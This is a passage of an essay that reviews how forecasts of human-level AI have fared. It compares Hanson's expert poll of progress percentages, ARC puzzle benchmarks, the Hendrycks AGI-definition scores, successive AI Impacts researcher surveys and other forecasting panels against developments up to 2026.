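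Christiano gave opinions on four other entries. He thought language processing had advanced by much more than another 20% in a decade, because it was getting difficult to name a language task that people did better than models. He found grasping hard to quantify, but thought it would be very hard to argue that robots had come less than 10% further in ten years. He guessed that they were roughly at human level in simulation. He didn't know how to measure computer-assisted training, but suspected that any reasonable measure would show far more than 5%. He thought early vision was close to human level or past it, unless Meese had meant scientists' understanding of human sight. He skipped knowledge representation because he didn't know what the term covered.

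Christiano also predicted that the same people would give much higher percentages if asked again. Asking them would be the fairest test of the method, but the respondents would have to cooperate. His judgement was not entirely hindsight, since about five years earlier he had called the estimates uninformative and given existing machine learning methods a better than 20% chance of scaling up to human-level AI.

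### Analogical and abstract reasoning

Psychologists and computer scientists later argued about the kind of puzzle Christiano had tried. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu had reported that language models could solve many text-based analogies without being shown any examples. Critics, including Mitchell, suspected that similar problems had appeared in the models' training data, and pointed to tests with a rearranged alphabet, in which the letter after *a* might be *q*. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) with evidence that models could handle these versions too. Mitchell's fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), compared people with GPT models on rearranged alphabets and on invented ones made of symbols, after checking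 that the models could follow the new order. Christiano's ten problems can't settle this dispute, because he took them from a public list.

Mitchell's group also works with puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The task is close to analogy because the solver has to see what the examples have in common.

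By 2026 the best models could solve most of the original puzzles. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether they could also use the rules they had found. For each of 400 puzzles, a model had to write a program that carried out the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, make up a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89% of the puzzles in the usual form. These three models and two open models passed all five further tests on only 21 to 58% of the puzzles, and on 1 to 8% of 50 new puzzles that the team wrote by hand.

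The last figure sounds worse than it is. A model that passed each of the five tests 60% of the time would pass all five on only about 8% of puzzles if the results were independent. The team also ran the models mostly at low reasoning effort, and it didn't measure how often ordinary people pass all five tests. For each new puzzle, it checked only that at least one colleague besides the puzzle's author could produce the right output. But GPT-5.4's results varied between runs, which suggests that it didn't have a firm grasp of the rules. It passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets.

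In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) found a similar unevenness in smaller models whose weights anyone can download. They generated 1,600 new puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten test grids for each puzzle. The best model got 63% of the grids right on average, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If models either understood a rule or didn't, those two figures would be about equal. The models did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid (up to 83%) and worst on counting (up to 33%).

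The newest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, gives a different impression. Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released it in March 2026. It uses small games instead of grids, and players get no instructions, so they have to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026), people solved all 135 games without preparation. A model's score on a level is the number of actions the second-best of ten first-time human players needed, divided by the number the model needed, then squared and capped at 100%. A model that finishes a level in twice as many actions as that person therefore gets 25%.

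When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.37%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that spring. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, which Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026), called both scandalously bad and scandalously good. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, at a cost of $26,000. If Astra finished every level and was equally efficient on each, that score would mean it needed about 26% more actions than a strong first-time player.

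Astra also has a second score of 99.9%, which differs because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning from one move to the next. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. The lower score, from the standard harness, is comparable with other models' scores because they play under the same conditions. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* (2026) reports that Astra solved 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them.

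ARC Prize says the games are closed environments and that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found the result impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability is. Nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how the system worked. Mitchell's group tested older models, so its findings don't show whether Astra has the same weaknesses.

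A gain of 3.5 points in fourteen years is still very hard to reconcile with these results. In 2012 no program could take an unfamiliar puzzle or game, work out its rules and solve it about as efficiently as a person. Mitchell could reasonably argue that the subfield is well short of human level, because human analogy-making also involves ordinary life, where programs may be much less reliable. But to defend 8.5%, she would have to treat most of what models now do on these tests as irrelevant.

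### Language processing

The constant-rate method failed most clearly on language. At a constant pace, language would have been 33% of the way to human level in 2026 by Cardie's estimate and 15% by Kautz's. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems against a well-educated adult. For reading and writing, it gives GPT-4 (2023) 6 points out of 10 and GPT-5 (2025) all 10. GPT-4 lost points because it struggled with individual letters, long documents and careful proofreading.

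Programs can read a long document, answer questions about it and correct its grammar, so "a third of the way to human level" is no longer a plausible description of them. Full marks on these tasks don't mean that models understand everything people write, because the example questions are in English and many are simple.

Peter Norvig had told Hanson that speech recognition had become usable while deeper question answering still had far to go, and that contrast still partly holds. GPT-5 got all 4 points for speech recognition but none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report that it made things up in more than 30% of cases on SimpleQA, a set of very specific questions that models must answer without searching the internet. They add that Anthropic's Claude models invented facts much less often, though still more often than people. Someone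 who counts reliable answers as part of language would therefore put the subfield below 100%, though still far above 33%.

### Robotic grasping

At the rate Aaron Dollar estimated, robotic grasping would have advanced by less than 0.6 points between 2014 and 2026, so even a modest gain would be many times larger than predicted. Christiano thought robots must have come more than 10% further in a decade, which is plausible, but he gave no measurements to support it.

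His remark about simulation is weak evidence for grasping outside the laboratory. A simulator has to simplify friction and the way soft objects bend, and it can give the robot perfect information about where everything is. A robot in a stranger's kitchen has to find a wet glass behind a pan and pick it up without breaking it. To score Dollar's entry properly, somebody would have to count how often robots succeed at such tasks in places they have never been, and compare that with how often people do.

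Tests of cognitive ability are little help. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure minds and not bodies. The nearest evidence comes from IntPhys 2, Meta's test of knowledge that a robot would need. A model watches a video and judges whether the events in it are physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models in 2025 did only slightly better than chance. A system that can't tell when an object is behaving impossibly will probably have trouble predicting how an unfamiliar object will move in its grip. However, robots can learn a good deal from practice without this kind of judgement.

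Grasping is the subfield where a pessimistic answer is easiest to defend. It is reasonable to believe that robots' hands are still far from human level, but much less reasonable to believe that they improved by less than 0.6 points in twelve years.

### Explanations people can understand

How well Thore Husfeldt's 2017 estimate of under 0.5% has held up depends on what he meant by "human understandable explanation". If he meant text that people can follow, the estimate has held up badly, because language models now produce such text on nearly any subject. It has held up fairly well if he meant a true account of why a program gave a particular answer, because progress on that has been much slower.

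Mitchell's group has tested this with grid puzzles. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had to state the rule in words as well as produce the answer, and people judged whether the rule was right. According to Beger and colleagues, such tests reveal that a model may reach the right answer by an unintended shortcut, or state a plausible rule and then fail to carry it out.

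Their own results cast more doubt on explanations. Even when a model had written a correct program for a rule, it often contradicted that rule in the other four tests. Each test took place in a fresh conversation, so the model could not see its program. But people rely on explanations to predict what a system will do next time, and a correct rule from one conversation was a poor guide to the same model's behaviour in another.

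Researchers can also look for explanations inside a model. Mondorf and colleagues examined how models represent grid puzzles internally, and found that the puzzles cluster more by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, than by the concepts people had used to sort them. This is progress in understanding a program, and most people in 2017 would probably have counted it towards Husfeldt's subfield. It also suggests why an explanation that people find easy to follow may be inaccurate, since the model doesn't organise the puzzles as people do.

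### Answers that are too vague to score

Three of the older entries can't be scored because Hanson didn't record what human level would mean for them. A person could judge computer-assisted training by how much students learn, how many stay on the course, or how well a program answers their questions. Wendy Hall's estimate of under 1% could be badly wrong if the measure is answering questions and still about right if it is how much students learn.

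Meese's entry has a similar problem. Early vision is the first stage of seeing, in which the brain picks out edges, contrast and movement, whereas most recent tests of AI involve reasoning about whole images. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, Khoja and Hiscott give scores of 43.8% for GPT-4o (May 2024), 70.8% for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 88.9% for people. This is rapid progress, but Meese may not have been asked about spatial reasoning. Models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they get the puzzles as text, so seeing still seems harder for them than reasoning about what they see.

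Knowledge representation may have mattered less than people expected. Researchers had spent decades writing facts in a form that programs could use, most famously in a huge database of common sense called CYC. In the discussion where Christiano posted his check, Zack M. Davis recalled that Hanson had expected AI that could use CYC to arrive "well before" AI that could use ordinary human writing. Language models that learned from ordinary writing came first, which fits McCluskey's warning that a rival method can make a subfield unnecessary. Davis also warned that people can easily judge old forecasts too subjectively, by asking afterwards whose general view seems to fit events better.

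### Hanson's later measure

Hanson gave The Blaze a median date of 2150, said he was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. He still gave little weight to impressive demonstrations, which had misled him in the 1980s. He preferred to look at who gets paid, and said that far more income goes to human workers than to machines, and that AI accounts for only a small part of what goes to machines. He wrote that the time to worry about AI displacing people will come once AI's share is high.

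Hanson explained the idea at more length on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, in *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, when GPT-3 was still the usual example of a language model. His proposed milestone is when computers and software earn as much as human workers. To estimate when that will happen, he again extrapolated from twenty years of past progress, a method that had earlier given him a figure of several centuries.

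Hanson had also studied how automated about 900 kinds of job were in the United States from 1999 to 2019. He found that automation did not accelerate and that the features of a job that made it likely did not change. Employment and pay changed no differently in jobs that became more automated than in the rest. This is good evidence that AI's effect on work in the 2010s fell short of the excitement about it. It is not much evidence about language models, which hardly any employer used before 2019.

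His more direct test for language models was whether customers would pay for them. He had bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that products like GPT-3 would bring in less than $1 billion over about ten years. Sales of language models have since far exceeded that, so by his own test he was too sceptical. He had also said that the AI boom of the 2010s was past its peak.

AI's share of total pay has an advantage over experts' percentages and over puzzles, because employers only pay for what is useful to them. But it depends on price as well as ability. Suppose AI did half of all the work in the economy at a hundredth of what people would charge. Its share of total pay would be only about 1%, which would wrongly suggest that AI hardly mattered. The measure is also slow to react, since firms need years to reorganise around a new technology. It is better for showing that AI has already changed the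 economy than for forecasting when AI will reach human level.

### A percentage calculated from tests

Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the expert's overall impression with a set of tests. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10 points, and a system that scores 100 has the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. This avoids one weakness of Hanson's poll, because every item on the list is a human ability rather than a research method.

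GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released 29 months later, scored 57%, a gain of about one point a month. At that rate, the total would rise the remaining 43 points in another 42 months, reaching 100% in early 2029. The formula for the fraction question gives the same date, since GPT-5 had covered 30 of the 73 points between GPT-4 and human level.

Two scores can't show whether progress follows a straight line. A line through these two reaches zero at the start of 2021, when GPT-3 already existed and would surely have earned some points. The same line gives about 70% for September 2026, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

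The larger problem appears when each ability gets its own line:

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Year of full marks at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Reached |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Reached |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 2026 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2032 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Never |
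| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | Never |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 2029 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 2027 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Never |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 | 2029 |

Three abilities did not improve. If they stayed where they were and the other seven reached full marks, the total would stop at 77%, so the line through the totals can reach 100% only if those three start to improve. As in Hanson's poll, the result depends on the choice of rule. On current trends, the median ability reaches human level in 2028 or 2029, and the slowest never does.

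The zero for storing long-term memories is the most serious. Models stop learning when their training ends, so they can't gain experience in a job as a new employee does. Companies partly make up for this by letting a model read very long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this method too costly and unreliable for tasks that take weeks. They warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

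An ability that scores zero can still improve, as reasoning about new problems did when it went from 0 to 7 between the same two models. Khoja and Hiscott examined the causes of each shortfall and expect ordinary engineering to fix most of them, but they think long-term memory needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. His median is close to the straight line's date, but he reached it by considering how researchers will solve each problem rather than by extending the trend.

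Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the scores, because excellent mathematics can then make up for a missing memory. He calculated a range of averages that penalize low scores increasingly heavily, then averaged across the range. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%. A straight line through these figures reaches 100% in 2036, seven years later than the line through the simple totals, even though both calculations cover the same two models with practically the same abilities.

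One of Fourati's averages, the geometric mean, depends heavily on how he treated scores of zero. A geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, so he replaced each zero with a tiny number and got 16% for GPT-5. If he had replaced GPT-5's zero for memory with 1%, the result would have been about 39%.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a more general criticism. The list of abilities comes from the psychological theory, and nobody chose it to make AI look good or bad. But researchers still have to decide how to adapt human tests for machines, how much weight to give each ability and how to combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and that two graders might score the same system differently.

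## How the direct date forecasts fared, 2016 to 2026

Constant-rate projections from Hanson's poll have done badly for language and abstract reasoning, but this favors asking researchers for dates only if their dates have been more accurate. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions about dates four times since 2016. Comparing the surveys shows how far the long-range forecasts have moved, and enough time has passed to check some of the short-range ones.

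### Four rounds of the same survey

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022, in October 2023 and in December 2024. Grace and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 rounds together. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round, which the group published only in September 2026, and a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives its dates. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance:

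| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

These dates come from averaging the respondents' fitted curves, so the 2016 figure for HLMI is later than the simple median of 2056. Published figures also differ by a year or two. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave 2059 as that year's HLMI date, and the original 2016 paper reported 122 years until full automation, which implies 2138.

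The HLMI date moved only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years in about fifteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another five years by the end of 2024. The date for full automation first moved 28 years later and then 66 years earlier.

A change of sample probably doesn't explain the jump in 2023. AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest.

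The jump is also less erratic than it sounds. Of the 32 individual tasks on both lists, researchers gave earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. Because more than a year had also passed, the average wait fell by a little over two years. These tasks were typically five to ten years away, so the wait fell by roughly a fifth to two-fifths. The wait for HLMI fell by a little more than a third, from 38 years to 24. Researchers may have shortened all their estimates by a similar proportion. But if one year's news can change their estimates that much, a forecast for the 2040s is accurate to within a decade or two at best.

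The wording of the question mattered as much in 2023 as it had in 2016. People who gave years for fixed probabilities put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the answers from people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Both waits were shorter than the 37 or 38 years of the combined 2022 forecast, so researchers had clearly moved towards earlier dates. But the two wordings differed by 17 years, which is more than the 13 years by which the combined date moved.

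The gap between the forecast dates for tasks and occupations has narrowed but was still 56 years in 2024. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers. For the 2023 answers, any average of the two curves reaches 50% between 2047 and 2116, so the usual headline date of 2047 is the earliest an average could give.

The people who reply have also changed in ways that are hard to correct for. In 2024, AI Impacts received replies from 2,052 researchers at 19,874 addresses (10%), before removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find names. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely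 to take part as the average person invited.

### The fraction question in 2023

The 2023 round also repeated the fraction question. Grace and colleagues extrapolated the answers at a constant rate and got a median of 19 years (2042) until a respondent's own area reached human level. The equivalent figure in 2016 was 40 years (2056).

The implied date therefore moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023. The direct date for HLMI moved by the same amount, from 2061 to 2047, so asking about past progress did not produce a steadier forecast. If the pace had stayed constant and the two samples had been alike, the implied wait would have fallen by seven years, from 40 to 33, but it fell by 21. One would expect this larger drop if progress had sped up, and 60% of the 2023 respondents said that their area had moved faster in the second half of their time there, while 17% said the first half.

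For a researcher with five years in an area, the median in 2023, a wait of 19 years corresponds to having seen about 21% of the distance to human-level performance covered. The typical answer in 2016 was equivalent to 13% in six years. Both percentages are small enough that a respondent could give either one without feeling that human-level AI was close.

The 2024 round probably also included the fraction question, because AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes the questions as almost identical every time. Portfolio reports only the direct dates.

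### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) compared the year AI first reached each milestone with the median year respondents had given for a 50% chance of reaching it.

Alexander calls his grading of when AI reached each milestone hard and subjective. For the poker milestone, three judges agreed that the program Pluribus had met it in 2019, when it beat professionals including a World Series champion. The survey's own standard is looser than Alexander's, counting a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Perhaps nobody has tried to build the best possible player of the video game Angry Birds, for example, so scoring only what labs have demonstrated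 makes some forecasts look more optimistic than they were.

By June 2023, Alexander marked eleven milestones as reached. The last column gives the answers from the 2022 round, which asked about the same milestones again:

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | Year reached | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020.5 | 2021 | 2025 |
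| Sort much longer lists than in training | 2021 | 2022 | 2027 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 | 2026.5 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2021 | 2025 |
| Turn a video into one from a new angle | 2026 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Transcribe accented speech as well as a person | 2026 | 2022 | 2027 |
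| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 | 2027 |
| Give good answers where no answer is definite | 2026 | 2022 | 2032 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a game | 2026 | 2022 | 2031 |

In Alexander's table, six milestones came early, two came on time, and eight came late or were overdue. This doesn't quite match his conclusion that the experts had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six, an accuracy he called "mind-boggling". Three of the eight late or overdue milestones arrived within a year of their forecast dates. The other five were still unmet in June 2023, although their dates had passed: phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, beating novices at Atari games after twenty minutes of practice, and folding laundry. Two of the early ones are also doubtful, because his later tables list speech transcription and new-angle video as unmet.

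The 2016 respondents predicted the overall pace well. They had put eleven of the 32 milestones at 2023 or earlier, and eleven had happened. They were much worse at predicting which ones. Only five of the eleven they picked had happened, and picking eleven at random would have matched about four.

The score also depends on how the question was worded. Alexander points out that people asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to classify images said 2020, while people asked how likely this was by 2026 said 50%. AI reached the milestone in 2021, so the first group was one year too optimistic and the second five years too pessimistic.

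June 2023 was too early for a final score because 15 of the 32 forecasts were for 2026. At that point, a milestone forecast for 2026 could only have arrived early or still be undecided. All six early arrivals were among these 15. The other nine fall due at the end of 2026, so a new count could make the 2016 respondents look either too cautious or too hopeful.

### Why the 2022 forecasts looked worse

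Alexander found that nine milestones had come earlier than the 2022 respondents predicted and none later. The lack of late milestones is uninformative, because the earliest date predicted in that round was 2024, so none could have been overdue by June 2023.

The rest of the evidence that the 2022 respondents forecast poorly is strong. They gave future dates for three milestones that AI had already reached, including poker, which they dated eight years too late. They may have been confused to see solved problems on the list. But about three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five more milestones that respondents had put between four and ten years away. Eight of the nine milestones were reached outside the range of dates the experts considered 90% likely.

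Alexander suspects that respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable and give much the same distance regardless of the year. If a task feels "six years away" in both 2016 and 2022, and AI manages it in 2023, the 2016 answer will look excellent and the 2022 answer poor, even though respondents knew no more in 2016 than in 2022. The medians are consistent with this, because many fell on round numbers. In 2016, fifteen of the 32 medians were exactly ten years ahead. In 2022, sixteen were exactly five years ahead and six were exactly ten.

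Between the two rounds, which were six years apart, 27 of the 32 dates moved later, and the median change was three years. This is halfway between keeping the same date and keeping it the same number of years away. The pattern is different for HLMI, which was forecast at 45 years away, then 38, 24 and 18, so respondents have clearly not been repeating the same number of years for human-level AI.

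Forecasts by people with good track records were not much steadier. Metaculus, a website where people predict events, gives more weight to users who have often been right. Its forecast for a fairly easy version of general AI started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, rose by about 15 years, and then fell steeply in April 2022. Alexander thought the last drop came from a Google paper that mostly confirmed what forecasters should already have expected.

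### Dates against centuries

On language, the 2016 date forecasts came much closer than Hanson's method. Kautz told Hanson that year that language had come 10% of the way to human level in twenty years. At that pace, it would have reached 13.5% in 2023. The survey respondents expected AI to write a history essay by 2023 and to answer open-ended questions better than an expert by 2026. It's just about possible that a program that does both is still less than a seventh of the way to human language, but someone relying on Kautz's figure would have been far less prepared for ChatGPT than someone relying on the survey.

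This is not a clean test of the two questions. The fraction question names no tasks, so its answers can't be checked against milestones such as writing a history essay. The 2016 respondents also answered the fraction question, and their answers implied a date of 2056. The milestone results instead favour a large group of mostly younger machine learning researchers over the handful of veterans whom Hanson asked. The larger group forecast robotics poorly too, expecting robots to fold laundry well by 2021 or 2022.

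### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a standing panel of AI experts. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In spring 2026 it asked about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

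The 2050 date is a conditional median, and half of 80% is 40%, so these answers together give roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an even chance only some years later. The date is later than the 2042 that AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI more than a year before, although the AGI definition leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes, and so should give an earlier date. The high bar of the 90th percentile and the different group of respondents may each explain some of the difference.

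The panel's short-range forecasts are easier to examine. The research organisation METR measures AI by how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks it can complete. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert predicted 2030. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037, although extending either group's prediction for the end of 2026 at the same pace also gives eight hours before the end of 2027.

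Some of them may have expected progress to slow after 2026. Any who didn't gave a date without checking it against the pace they had just predicted, as the 2016 respondents seem to have given HLMI dates without consulting their own estimates of past progress.

One of the panel's earlier results is in dispute. *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks, and a 28% chance of slow progress. A commenter who compared the post with the full report thought it very possible that the post had significantly misreported the answers to the scenario question. Until that is settled, the 23% is a poor figure to compare with probabilities from other surveys.

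An average would in any case hide how much the experts disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 question about whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81%, and another quarter gave 30%.

### No agreed arrival to score against

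Researchers now disagree about whether human-level AI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% said such a system exists, and another 24% expected one within two years. But 52% thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and the definition is much looser than HLMI's.

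Some forecasters expect much faster progress than survey respondents do. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who criticised Hanson's method in 2022, now expects very rapid progress very soon.

Nobody yet knows whether 2042, 2098 or 2392 is closest to the truth. If HLMI hasn't arrived by 2027, that will do little to settle the question, because the 2023 respondents gave it only a 10% chance of arriving by then.
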